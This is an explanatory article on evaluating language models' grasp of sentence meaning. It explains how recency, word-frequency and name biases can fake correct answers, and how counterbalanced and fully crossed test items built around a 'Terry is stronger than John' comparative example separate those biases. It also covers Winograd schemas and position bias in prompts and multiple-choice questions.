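# Testing whether language models understand sentence meaning: position, recency, name and adjective biases, and the counterbalanced sentences that separate them

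## What these tests measure, and how a right answer can mislead

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. To test whether such a program also understands what sentences mean, researchers give it short passages with a missing word that follows from the rest, and check whether it supplies that word. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, wrote passages that begin with two general statements, such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are." The passages then give a fact, "Terry is stronger than John," and end with a sentence that has a gap, "Therefore, Terry will be ____ than John." The choices are "faster" and "slower," and anyone who has understood the first sentence chooses "faster."

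A model can also reach "faster" without using that sentence. It may favour whichever candidate came last (recency bias). In the order above, the last candidate is "slower," so recency bias produces the wrong answer. If the two general statements are swapped, the meaning stays the same but the bias produces the right answer. The model may also give "faster" a higher probability in almost any sentence because the word was more common in the text it learned from (vocabulary bias). Or, if "Terry" often appeared near words for speed in that text, the model may make Terry the faster of the two whatever the earlier sentences stated (name bias). Weissweiler and colleagues expected all three biases and wrote matched versions of each item to look for them.

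A confound is a feature that accompanies the right answer and offers a rival explanation for it. Confounds also occur outside word order and names. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, a test set for sentence meaning, point out that "teacher" occurs with "teach" far more often than with "learn," so a model asked who taught whom can do well from word association. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, treats the problem as one of discriminant validity, the social scientists' term for whether a test measures its target or something that accompanies it. Porada's example is coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing, where five years of reported progress shrank to very little once every system ran on the same underlying language model.

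Confounds can also raise the score a model has to beat above chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. With two candidates, chance level is 50%. But if the right answer happens to come last in 80 of 100 items, always picking the last candidate scores 80%, so a model has to beat 80%. Small test sets also add noise. If ten programs guess at random on a well-known set of 273 pronoun questions, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best one scores above 55%.

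### Where the probabilities come from

These tests all rely on the probabilities a model assigns to words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) describes two main ways of training a model to produce them. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, learns to fill gaps. Given "The ____ walked", it returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 words and pieces of words. An autoregressive model, the type behind today's chatbots, learns to continue a text. Given "The", it returns a probability for each possible next word, then does the same for "The dog", and so on.

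Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string. If "dog" has probability 0.01 after "The," and "walked" has probability 0.02 after "The dog," then "dog walked" has probability 0.0002 after "The." The products shrink fast, so researchers usually add logarithms instead.

To score the Terry item with a masked model, the tester compares the probabilities of "faster" and "slower" at the gap and counts the item as right if "faster" is more probable. With an autoregressive model, the tester can fill the gap both ways and compare the probabilities of the two finished texts. The item can count as right even if another word, such as "taller," is more probable than both. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a word, they mean only this difference in probability.

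The remaining method is to ask the model a question, such as whether one sentence follows from another, in a prompt, which is a text that the model continues. Some companies do not give outsiders access to their models' probabilities, so prompting is the only option for those models. Oba and Sugawara had to use it for OpenAI's GPT-5. A prompted model has to follow the instructions as well as understand the sentence under test. Smaller models often fail to follow the instructions, and a low score from them may reflect only that failure.

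### Minimal pairs and constructions

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, only one of which is acceptable, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat" for grammar. BLiMP, the best-known English collection, contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart, the majority of human raters agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs they checked, but individual judgments matched it only 88.6% of the time.

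These tests need sentence pairs that test meaning, and many of them draw on constructions. In Construction Grammar, a school of linguistics, a construction is a stored pairing of a form with a meaning. "She doesn't eat fish, let alone meat" conveys that she is less likely to eat meat than fish, and it is hard to see how general rules of syntax could derive that from the words "let" and "alone." The opening item uses another construction, the comparative correlative, as in "The longer the bake, the browner the colour." This means roughly "if the bake is longer, the colour will be browner," although the sentence contains no "if." Constructions suit tests of understanding because the pattern carries part of the meaning, so a model that knows only the individual words would miss that part.

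A model can recognise the pattern without being able to use it. Weissweiler and colleagues tested recognition with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations of sentences. The probe had to distinguish "The harder the two cats fight," which begins a comparative correlative, from "The harder two fight the cats," which has the same words but does not begin one. It could do this from the third layer onwards in every model they examined, and on sentences collected from the web it was at least 80% accurate from the middle layers onwards. The same models performed at about chance when filling the gap in items like the Terry one.

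Oba and Sugawara found a related gap when they followed the OLMo-2 family of models through training. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammar, levelled off after about 50 billion words and word pieces, but accuracy on their own meaning pairs kept rising until training ended. A good grammar score is therefore rather weak evidence that a model understands meaning.

The 2022 failures are not reliable evidence about current systems. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions in *CxMP* correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still got some wrong.

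### What counts as understanding

Under the working definition behind these tests, a model understands a sentence if its answer changes when the meaning changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. If the fact about Terry becomes "Terry is weaker than John," the answer has to become "slower." If the two general statements are swapped, or the two people are called Anna and Maria, it has to remain "faster." A model that always favours "faster" fails when the meaning changes, and one that picks the last candidate fails when the general statements are swapped. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) gives a similar definition, in which competent performance depends only on the linguistic properties that fluent speakers rely on.

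A model can answer a question correctly without understanding the sentence. Oba and Sugawara describe a model that is given "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and correctly identifies Gianna as the one who provided the receipt. When asked who received it, the model still favours Gianna. Choosing the first name in the sentence explains both answers, and a test with only the first question would have credited the model with understanding the sentence.

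This standard is behavioural, so it covers what a model does with sentences and not what happens inside it. Porada gives the usual reason for accepting it, that nobody can observe meaning directly but we can examine the inferences that people or programs draw from a sentence. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object in *Why We Care About Understanding* that competence is behavioural, a matter of what an agent succeeds in doing, while understanding is a cognitive state, a mental model of how the parts of a domain fit together. They add that observers usually see only a little of an agent's behaviour, often under routine conditions, where robust competence and brittle imitation look alike. That seems right, and it is the best argument for testing each item in several versions, because success that collapses when an irrelevant detail changes counts as evidence against understanding,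 on their view and on most others.

Weissweiler and colleagues call their test a "lower bound" on a model's understanding, because a model can draw one inference correctly without grasping the construction's whole meaning. The test gives a lower bound only if shortcuts can't produce the right answers. If a last-word rule could have produced them, a model could pass without understanding the construction at all.

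In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard for semantic competence, requiring three abilities together. The first is knowing words, including which things a word picks out in the world and which it would pick out if the world were different. The second is combining word meanings into the meaning of a sentence, traditionally the conditions under which the sentence is true. The third is combining successive sentences into one developing picture of what is being discussed. They illustrate this with "A farmer worked in his field. He dreamed of the harvest." If "Every" replaces "A," the second sentence no longer works, because "every farmer" introduces no particular person for "he" to refer to.

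By this measure, the Terry item tests one part of sentence meaning. It does not test whether the model can connect "stronger" with strong people. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), whether language models have any such referential competence is more controversial than whether they grasp how words relate to one another. But Zhu and colleagues also gather their evidence from behaviour, so their objection to the narrower tests is that they sample too little of it.

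### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque proposed an earlier test that used paired sentences to guard against shortcuts, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," where "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Each pair of sentences like this is a Winograd schema, and the machine must always work out what the pronoun refers to.

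A rule that ignores the word that changes between twins gets exactly one of the two sentences right. For example, the rule "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" picks the suitcase in both sentences, but the right answer is the trophy in one and the suitcase in the other. Rules based on the first noun, the more frequent noun or the grammatical subject also choose the same noun in both sentences. If the test includes one twin from each pair, chosen at random, all of these rules have an expected score of 50%, while people score close to 100%.

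Levesque also set conditions on the sentences to try to exclude rules that do use the changed word. He ruled out the pair "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]," because pills cannot be pregnant, so the adjective alone gives the answer. He also ruled out a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going "so fast" or "so slow," since "racecar" and "fast" appear together in text often enough to give the answer away. Both sentences in a pair had to sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader would not notice the ambiguity. Such sentences were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three schemas an hour.

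The conditions held up less well than the logic of the twins. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems reached 58% on a set of sixty pronoun problems. By November 2019 a system had passed 90% on the standard collection. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas did not amount to having common sense, and that flaws in the sentences may account for part of the success. Porada found that large language models that had nearly solved Winograd-style tests were still less accurate than specialised systems on some kinds of pronoun in ordinary text. Twins ensure that a system gains nothing from position or frequency alone, but they cannot guarantee that it succeeds by using the ability the test was meant to measure.

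### Why the comparison stays inside a pair

A test can't replace sentence pairs with a probability threshold and call every sentence above it acceptable. Writing about grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses it grammatically.

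"He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store" are both grammatical, but the first is more probable because people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. If "herself" is added to the end of each, only the Cordelia sentence is still grammatical, but "He went to the store herself" may still get the higher probability because its message is so much more common. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge," presumably because people usually write about one moon.

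Pairing two sentences with the same message cancels out the probability of that message. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of the message, $\varepsilon$ the small chance that a writer makes an error in expressing it, and $K$ the number of different possible errors. In the simplest case, a grammatical sentence has a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)$, and a version of it with one particular error has a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon/K)\,P(m)$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $P(m)$ and leaves $K/\varepsilon$, which is large whether the message is common or rare. If the two sentences have unrelated messages, the message probabilities do not cancel.

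Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, as expected if both depend on a shared message, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in human ratings. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. They measured this with the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of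 the time.

Critics of the method, among them the linguist Evelina Leivada, object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit what it tests, and that probability was never a pure measure of grammar. Their reply is a convincing defence of the measurement, but it leaves open whether models and people judge sentences in the same way, which was at least part of the critics' point.

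The argument applies only partly to tests of meaning. "Terry will be faster than John" and "Terry will be slower than John" have the same length, names and topic, so comparing them cancels those factors. But both sentences are grammatical, and they express different messages in different words. If "faster" is the more likely word in general, it has an advantage before the model has processed anything about strength, and comparing the two sentences doesn't remove it. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the continuation identical and change the sentence before it, so the continuation's word frequencies are the same on both sides of the comparison.

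## How a counterbalanced set of sentences is built

A counterbalanced set starts from one item with a clear right answer and a believable wrong one. The item about Terry and John has four sentences, and the reasons for including each one explain much of the design.

### Building the base item

Weissweiler and colleagues began with a template, "The ADJ1-er you are, the ADJ2-er you are." With "strong" and "fast" in the slots, it becomes "The stronger you are, the faster you are." They drew the adjectives at random, so a model often can't learn from its training text whether the statement holds and has to take it from the passage. They then added the fact about two people, whose names they also drew at random, and the conclusion with the gap. A model that can apply the general statement should give "faster" a high probability in the gap.

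The probability of "faster" can only be called high in comparison with that of a rival word. The obvious rival is "slower," but it hasn't yet appeared in the passage, so a model could favour "faster" just because it had occurred recently. Weissweiler and colleagues therefore added a second general statement using the antonyms of both adjectives, "The weaker you are, the slower you are." Each candidate now occurs once, in the same kind of sentence. The right answer stays the same, because if people get faster as they get stronger, they also get slower as they get weaker.

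The antonym statement removes one shortcut but makes room for another, recency bias, because one of the two statements has to come second.

### Three variations on the base item

The base version, S1, opens with "The stronger you are, the faster you are," followed by "The weaker you are, the slower you are." The fact that Terry is stronger than John comes next, followed by the gap. The correct word is "faster," and the candidate nearest the gap is "slower."

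S2 reverses the two general statements, so "The weaker you are, the slower you are" comes first and "The stronger you are, the faster you are" second. The words, the fact and the conclusion are the same as in S1, and "faster" is still correct, but it is now also the nearest candidate.

S3 swaps the second adjectives between the statements, giving "The stronger you are, the slower you are" and "The weaker you are, the faster you are." Terry is still the stronger of the two, so the correct word is now "slower." The passage contains the same words as before, and the correct one is still in the first statement, with the wrong one nearer the gap. A recency bias should therefore hurt S1 and S3 about equally, and a difference between their scores suggests that the adjectives themselves are affecting the answer. The published schema for S3 has a misprint in the fact, where the same name appears on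 both sides of "than." Weissweiler and colleagues' May 2023 talk slides have the intended wording, "Terry is stronger than John."

S4 swaps the names in both the fact and the conclusion: "John is stronger than Terry. Therefore, John will be ____ than Terry." The general statements are the same as in S1, and "faster" is correct. If a model has learned to associate Terry with speed, its preference for "faster" should weaken here.

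S3 is the least controlled of the three variations, because swapping the adjectives can also change how believable the general statement is. Many readers would more readily believe that strong people are fast than that they are slow. A model that fails S3 may favour the word "faster" everywhere, or it may be relying on what it has learned about strong people. Choosing adjectives at random reduces this problem because many pairs, such as loud and young, carry no expectation either way, but some pairs still do.

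*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) scores sentences with believable implications separately from those with unbelievable ones. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" believably implies that the huge rock is harder to lift, while "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift.

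### When the answer must stay and when it must change

A competent model should keep its choice in S2 and S4, where the correct word is the same as in S1, and switch in S3.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the distinction between invariance tests and directional tests into language testing from software engineering. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and requires the output to stay the same. A directional test changes something relevant and requires the output to change in a known way. The paper applied both to Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative. In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the verdict in 20.8% of cases. In a directional test, adding a rude sentence such as "You are lame" made the verdict more positive in 34.6% of cases.

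Another pair of tests by Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to S4. Two models had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Replacing a name with the same new name in both questions should not have changed the verdict, but the models failed on 9% to 12% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question meant that the questions were no longer duplicates, and the models failed on 30% to 35% of cases.

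S4 changes the names everywhere. The 2022 set has no version that changes them in only one place, such as "John is stronger than Terry. Therefore, Terry will be ____ than John," where the correct word is "slower." In all four schemata the conclusion is about the stronger person, so a program could get S1 to S4 right by ignoring the names, finding the statement that contains "stronger," and copying the other comparative from it. The same program would get the example above wrong.

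Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a test of everyday knowledge, build changes of this kind into every item. An item has two contexts and two target sentences. In one context the piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left. In the other, Ali turns right. The targets place the piano to Ali's right or to Ali's left, and each target fits exactly one context. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the contexts and $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the targets, a competent model should satisfy both

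$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2 \mid C_1) < P(T_2 \mid C_2).$$

A target that is common in general has no advantage, because it has to be more probable in one context and less probable in the other. S1 and S3 form the same kind of double pair, with "faster" correct after one set of statements and "slower" correct after the other. Ivanova and colleagues create contrasts by replacing a concept with its opposite ("left" with "right") or by swapping two people or objects within a sentence. S3 roughly corresponds to the first method, and the missing version of the Terry item would use the second, swapping two people.

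Oba and Sugawara adapted the 2022 test for their own collection, and their version has a similar flaw. One template reads "The harder you work, the stronger you become. N1 works harder than N2," and the model has to decide whether N1 or N2 becomes stronger. Because the candidates are names, there is no need for an antonym statement, and the frequency of "stronger" favours neither answer. But in both question variants for this construction, the right answer is the person named first, even after they swap the names, so a model can solve every item by choosing the first name. Most of their other two-person constructions prevent this, because one variant asks who gave something and the other asks who received it.

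### Counting decision flips

Weissweiler and colleagues measured the effect of each variation by comparing it with S1 item by item. They report the percentage of items with a decision flip, which is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The definition rests on correctness, so a flip means something different in S3. In S2 and S4 the correct word is the same as in S1, and a flip means that the model changed its word when it should have kept it. In S3 the correct word is different, and a flip means that the model kept its word when it should have changed it. A model that always favours "faster" is right on S1 and wrong on S3, so it flips on every such item. (One of the eight models came close, with flips on more than 99% of items.)

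A perfect model would have a flip rate of zero, but so would a model that is wrong both times. Random guessing gives about 50%. The flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

The flip rate and the change in accuracy are linked. Suppose that putting the statements in the S2 order turns 30 out of 100 items from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The flip rate is the sum, 40%, and accuracy rises by the difference, 20 points. If 20 items had changed each way, the flip rate would still be 40%, but accuracy would have stayed the same.

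Weissweiler and colleagues gave only S1 and S2 accuracies in their main results and used flips for all three biases. A recency bias pushes every item towards the right answer in S2 and away from it in S1, so it shows up in the average accuracies. A preference for particular adjectives helps the items where the favoured word is correct and hurts the others. These effects can cancel in the average, in which case only flips reveal the preference.

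### The size of the set, and what the models did recognise

Weissweiler and colleagues chose 20 adjectives and their antonyms by hand, took 33 common names, and generated 144,800 sentences. They picked the adjectives from the vocabulary of RoBERTa, one of the models in the study. A masked model fills a gap with a single vocabulary entry, so it could not fill the gap with a comparative that it splits into two pieces.

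The simplest way to fill a template, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe, is to take every combination of the listed words. That would have produced too many sentences here, since 20 × 19 ordered pairs of adjectives and 33 × 32 ordered pairs of names already give 401,280 for S1 alone. The 144,800 are therefore a selection from the possible combinations.

Weissweiler and colleagues tested eight masked models: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa (a version of BERT with longer, improved training), and four of Microsoft's DeBERTa. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. To show that the task was fair for such models, they compared it with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the similarly sized GPT-2 had done well without special training.

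The companion experiment, in which a probe recognised the form of the comparative correlative well, also needed counterbalancing. The probe received the average of a model's internal representations of the words in a sentence. The two sentences about fighting cats can share all their words because "fight" can be used with or without an object. A small grammar generated thousands of such sentences, sometimes with extra phrases before, between or after the two halves. The training and test sentences used different adverbs, numbers, nouns and verbs.

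Weissweiler and colleagues also balanced features that might have revealed the answer. They drew equal numbers of positive and negative sentences at every value of sentence length, position of each half, and distance between the halves. They then trained the probe on sentences from the lowest quarter of each range and tested it on the whole range. DeBERTa was close to perfect, and BERT was the weakest of the three families. They acknowledge one remaining flaw. The negative sentence "The harder two fight the cats" has an unlikely reading as a comparative correlative, in which "two" means two people.

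They then repeated the experiment with 9,710 positive and 533 negative examples from C4, a large collection of web text. These sentences were more varied, but the two classes no longer contained the same words. At the embedding layer, the first stage of a model, each word still has its own representation. According to the 2023 slides, the probe scored 50% there on the generated sentences and 80% on the web sentences, so the words alone were enough to classify most of the web sentences correctly. An accuracy of 80% in the middle layers on web sentences is therefore weak evidence of recognition, and the case for it rests mainly on the generated sentences.

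### One change at a time, or every combination

S2, S3 and S4 each differ from S1 in one feature, so only that feature can have caused a flip against S1. In the slides, by contrast, S4 swaps the names and also puts the antonym statement first, so a flip against S1 could come from either change.

The alternative is to test every combination of the three features. Statisticians call this a full factorial or fully crossed design. With two versions of each feature, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The table pairs the two adjectives of each general statement.

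| Changed from S1 | First statement | Second statement | Stronger person | Correct word | Candidate nearest the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (S1) | stronger, faster | weaker, slower | Terry | faster | slower |
| Order (S2) | weaker, slower | stronger, faster | Terry | faster | faster |
| Adjectives (S3) | stronger, slower | weaker, faster | Terry | slower | faster |
| Names (S4) | stronger, faster | weaker, slower | John | faster | slower |
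| Order and adjectives | weaker, faster | stronger, slower | Terry | slower | slower |
| Order and names | weaker, slower | stronger, faster | John | faster | faster |
| Adjectives and names | stronger, slower | weaker, faster | John | slower | faster |
| All three | weaker, faster | stronger, slower | John | slower | slower |

With these words, S1 to S4 are not balanced as a group. A model that always picks "faster" gets three of the four right, and a model that always picks the nearest candidate gets one. Over all eight cells, each of these rules scores half. Weissweiler and colleagues never pooled the four schemata into one score, so the imbalance doesn't affect their results, but it would affect anyone who reuses the schemata as they are for a benchmark.

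The four missing cells can also reveal effects that S1 hides. Take an invented model and look at its margin, the log-probability of the correct word minus that of the incorrect one. Let understanding add $c$ to the margin, let a liking for "faster" add $f$ when "faster" is correct and subtract it otherwise, and let recency add $r$ when the correct word is nearest the gap and subtract it otherwise. With $c = 1$, $f = 2$ and $r = 1.5$, the margins are:

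- S1: $c + f - r = 1.5$, right
- S2: $c + f + r = 4.5$, right
- S3: $c - f - r = -2.5$, wrong
- order and adjectives both changed: $c - f + r = 0.5$, right

Recency has a large effect in this model. When "slower" is correct, the order of the statements determines whether the model answers correctly. But a tester with only the four schemata would report no recency bias, because the model's bias toward "faster" keeps S1 above zero and so nothing flips between S1 and S2.

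The average margin over all eight cells is exactly $c$, the quantity the test is meant to measure. The average over S1 to S4 alone is $c + (f - r)/2$, so the biases distort the estimate unless $f = r$.

In this example the three influences add up, and the surprise comes from reducing each margin to right or wrong. Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. In a two-factor example in statistics notes from Purdue University, the fitted equation shows that raising the second factor lowers the result by about 1.2 when the first factor is low, but raises it by about 16 when the first factor is high. An experimenter who started with both low and changed one at a time would have concluded that the second factor hardly matters. For two features, the interaction is the result with both changed, plus the result with neither changed, minus the two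 results with one changed (up to a constant divisor), so it can't be calculated without the cell where both have changed.

In the Terry test, an interaction between order and adjectives would mean that the model's bias toward "faster" varies with the order of the statements. This is quite plausible, since a model may default to "faster" when the statement about "stronger" is far from the gap, but use that statement when it is close. S1 and S3 measure the bias toward "faster" only in the far position.

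The interaction between names and adjectives matters even more, because the 2022 study defines name bias as a learned link between a name and an adjective, which is an interaction of this kind. One model might link Terry with "faster" and John with "slower," so that it is right when the correct conclusion is that Terry is faster or John is slower, and wrong otherwise. Another might simply do better on items about Terry, whichever adjective is correct. Both models are right on S1, where Terry is faster, and wrong on S4, where John is faster. They differ on S3, where Terry is slower, but a failure there could equally come from a general bias toward "faster." The cell with both adjectives and names changed, where John is slower, separates the two models, because the one with the learned links gets it right and the other gets it wrong.

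The other two interactions, one between order and names and one among all three features, have no obvious explanation. A large value for either would mostly be a reason to check the items for an odd name or adjective.

Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, used a fully crossed set of eight versions to study how three small models keep track of who has which property. The passages contain facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue," followed by a question about one of the two. The three features are Lina's colour, Niko's colour and the person in question. Shu takes the difference in score between the two candidate answers, always subtracting in the same direction, and calculates each effect as

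$$m_X = \frac{1}{8}\sum \chi_X \, m,$$

where $m$ is that difference in one version and $\chi_X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the version and on the effect $X$. Eight versions yield eight numbers: an average, three separate effects, three interactions between two features and one among all three. Because the subtraction always runs the same way, a constant preference for one candidate ends up in the average and doesn't contaminate the rest.

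The correct answer in this design depends on an interaction between the colours and the question, since Lina's colour matters only when the question is about Lina. If Shu had started from a question about Lina and changed one feature at a time, Niko's colour would have looked irrelevant. The models' internal representations contained a strong component for how the two colours combined. Shu could check whether this component depended on the question only because each pair of facts appeared with both questions. Between 82% and 94% of it, depending on the model, was common to both questions.

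Changing one feature at a time makes sense when each extra condition takes a lot of work. Extra sentences for a language model take almost none, so there seems to be little reason to stop at four. If the set is limited to four, a better choice is S1 and the three sentences that differ from it in exactly two features. Each simple rule then scores 50%, as it does over all eight, but each feature's own effect can't be separated from the interaction of the other two.

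Later test sets have moved towards crossing their factors. Oba and Sugawara combined about 300 sentence pairs per construction with two question variants, four kinds of noun and, for most constructions, a swap of the two participants, which produced about 43,000 items. In their follow-up sentences, Scivetti and colleagues jointly balanced the order of the two objects and whether "easier" or "harder" was the correct word.

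### A checklist for a new set

1. Write one item in which the answer follows from the passage, and put both candidates into the passage equally often, in the same kind of sentence.
2. List the features that should not matter, such as order, names and the candidate words themselves. Build every combination, so that each feature favours the right answer in exactly half of the cells.
3. For every piece of information the answer depends on, include a version in which that piece changes and the answer changes with it. In the Terry item these are the general statement and the fact about the two people.
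4. Restrict each slot to words that fit. Ivanova and colleagues label their fillers, so that a template about something bouncing accepts a ball or a tyre but not a desk. Ribeiro and colleagues let a masked model suggest words for a slot and then filter the suggestions by hand.
5. Keep the same fillers across all versions of an item, and vary them between items. Oba and Sugawara used common nouns, female names, male names and labels such as "Name B," because each kind brings its own associations.
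6. Add a control sentence, a matched sentence without the meaning under test. Scivetti and colleagues replace "let alone" with "or" and measure how much the construction itself shifts the model's preference.
7. Read one completed example from every cell aloud. This catches misprints like the one in S3, and also stilted wording, a fault that Scivetti and colleagues find in the 2022 items.
8. Give a sample to people. Oba and Sugawara had three native speakers answer each of 896 items. The majority chose the intended answer on every comparative-correlative item, but on only 68% of the items with sentences like "She kicked at the ball," where the question was whether the kick had succeeded.
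9. Run a few blind rules over the finished set: always the first candidate, always the last, always the more frequent word, always the first name. Any rule that scores well above 50% has found a gap in the balancing.

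## Word position and recency

Suppose a model picks the last candidate on 30 items out of every 100 and guesses on the other 70, and its guesses stay the same when the two general statements swap places. It gets about 35 of those 70 right. In S1, where the wrong word comes last, it misses the other 30 and scores 35%. In S2, where the right word comes last, it gets all 30 right and scores 65%. A tester who had written only S2 items would see a score well above chance from a model that understood nothing. With both orders, the tester would see an average of 50% and a flip rate of 30%. A preference for the first candidate would produce the same pattern with the two scores exchanged.

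### Eight models in two orders

The two BERT models that Weissweiler and colleagues tested behave almost exactly like this imaginary model. The last two columns of the table follow from the flip rate and the change in accuracy. All figures are percentages of items.

| Model | S1 accuracy | S2 accuracy | Flips | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.65 | 64.64 | 26.98 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
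| BERT-large | 36.85 | 67.21 | 30.44 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.60 | 52.84 | 9.91 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.71 | 68.00 | 14.33 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.72 | 49.80 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 50.88 | 51.40 | 7.04 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| DeBERTa-XL | 47.73 | 49.33 | 5.46 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.34 | 48.72 | 3.59 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

BERT-base gained 27 points from S1 to S2 and flipped on 27% of items, so nearly every flip was in the direction recency predicts. On the items that did not flip, it was right 52% of the time, about chance.

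BERT might also have gained in S2 because the whole relevant statement moves closer to the gap, along with the right word, and a model might make better use of a nearby statement. But a model that could not use the distant statement would guess in S1 and score about 50%. Both BERT models scored about 37%, so something biased them towards the wrong word.

RoBERTa-base showed the opposite pattern. Its accuracy fell by almost 9 points when the right word came last, and 94% of its flips were from right to wrong, which suggests a bias toward the earlier word. Weissweiler and colleagues describe the recency bias of the RoBERTa models as small but clearly present. That fits the large version but not the base version. The mistake is easy to make because a flip rate counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right together.

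RoBERTa-large averaged 62% over the two orders, the highest of the eight models. The paper calls this close to chance. That seems a bit harsh, although averaging removes only the effect of order, so other biases could still affect the score.

DeBERTa's results are the hardest to interpret. All four versions scored close to 50% in both orders and rarely flipped their answers when the order changed, but this doesn't rule out a recency bias. Swapping the adjectives (S3) flipped between 82% and 99.7% of their answers, and a preference this strong can hide an effect of order, as in the example with invented margins. The paper doesn't report the margins that would reveal such an effect.

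### Worked examples in the prompt

Weissweiler and colleagues expected a recency bias because of an earlier finding about few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples followed by a new case. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, followed by an unlabelled review. They tried every possible order of the labelled reviews in each of ten sets of four. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

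To find the reason, they varied the mix and order of the labels. After three Positive examples followed by one Negative, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, even though half the test reviews were Positive. Two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones also biased it strongly towards Negative, so using equal numbers of each label did not remove the problem.

Recency bias also appeared when the answers were facts instead of labels. When the prompt contained four solved questions, the model repeated the first two answers 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points more often than it should have, and the last two 14.3 and 16.1 points more often. Accuracy still varied a lot from prompt to prompt with 16 examples, and in some cases with larger models.

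These experiments are several years old, and the only newer evidence here on worked examples is about copying. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, tested whether models can tell if one Japanese sentence follows from another. For example, "Taro is heavy" doesn't follow from "Taro is heavier than Hanako", since both may be light. The researchers put one solved example before each problem. When the example came from the same template and so had the same answer, all three models tested this way improved. When it was closely related but had a different answer, GPT-4o still did slightly better than with no example, Llama-70B did worse, and Swallow-70B, a version of Llama with extra training on Japanese, did much worse. A single example can't show a recency effect because there is no order to vary,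 but the results suggest that part of Swallow's improvement with same-template examples came from copying the answer.

### Answer options

Researchers most often test current models for position effects with multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option, exam-style questions. They ran every question four times, with the right answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between the best and worst of the four accuracies. A model with no position effect would have a gap of about zero. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for questions in English. In the last column, the prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step."

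| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

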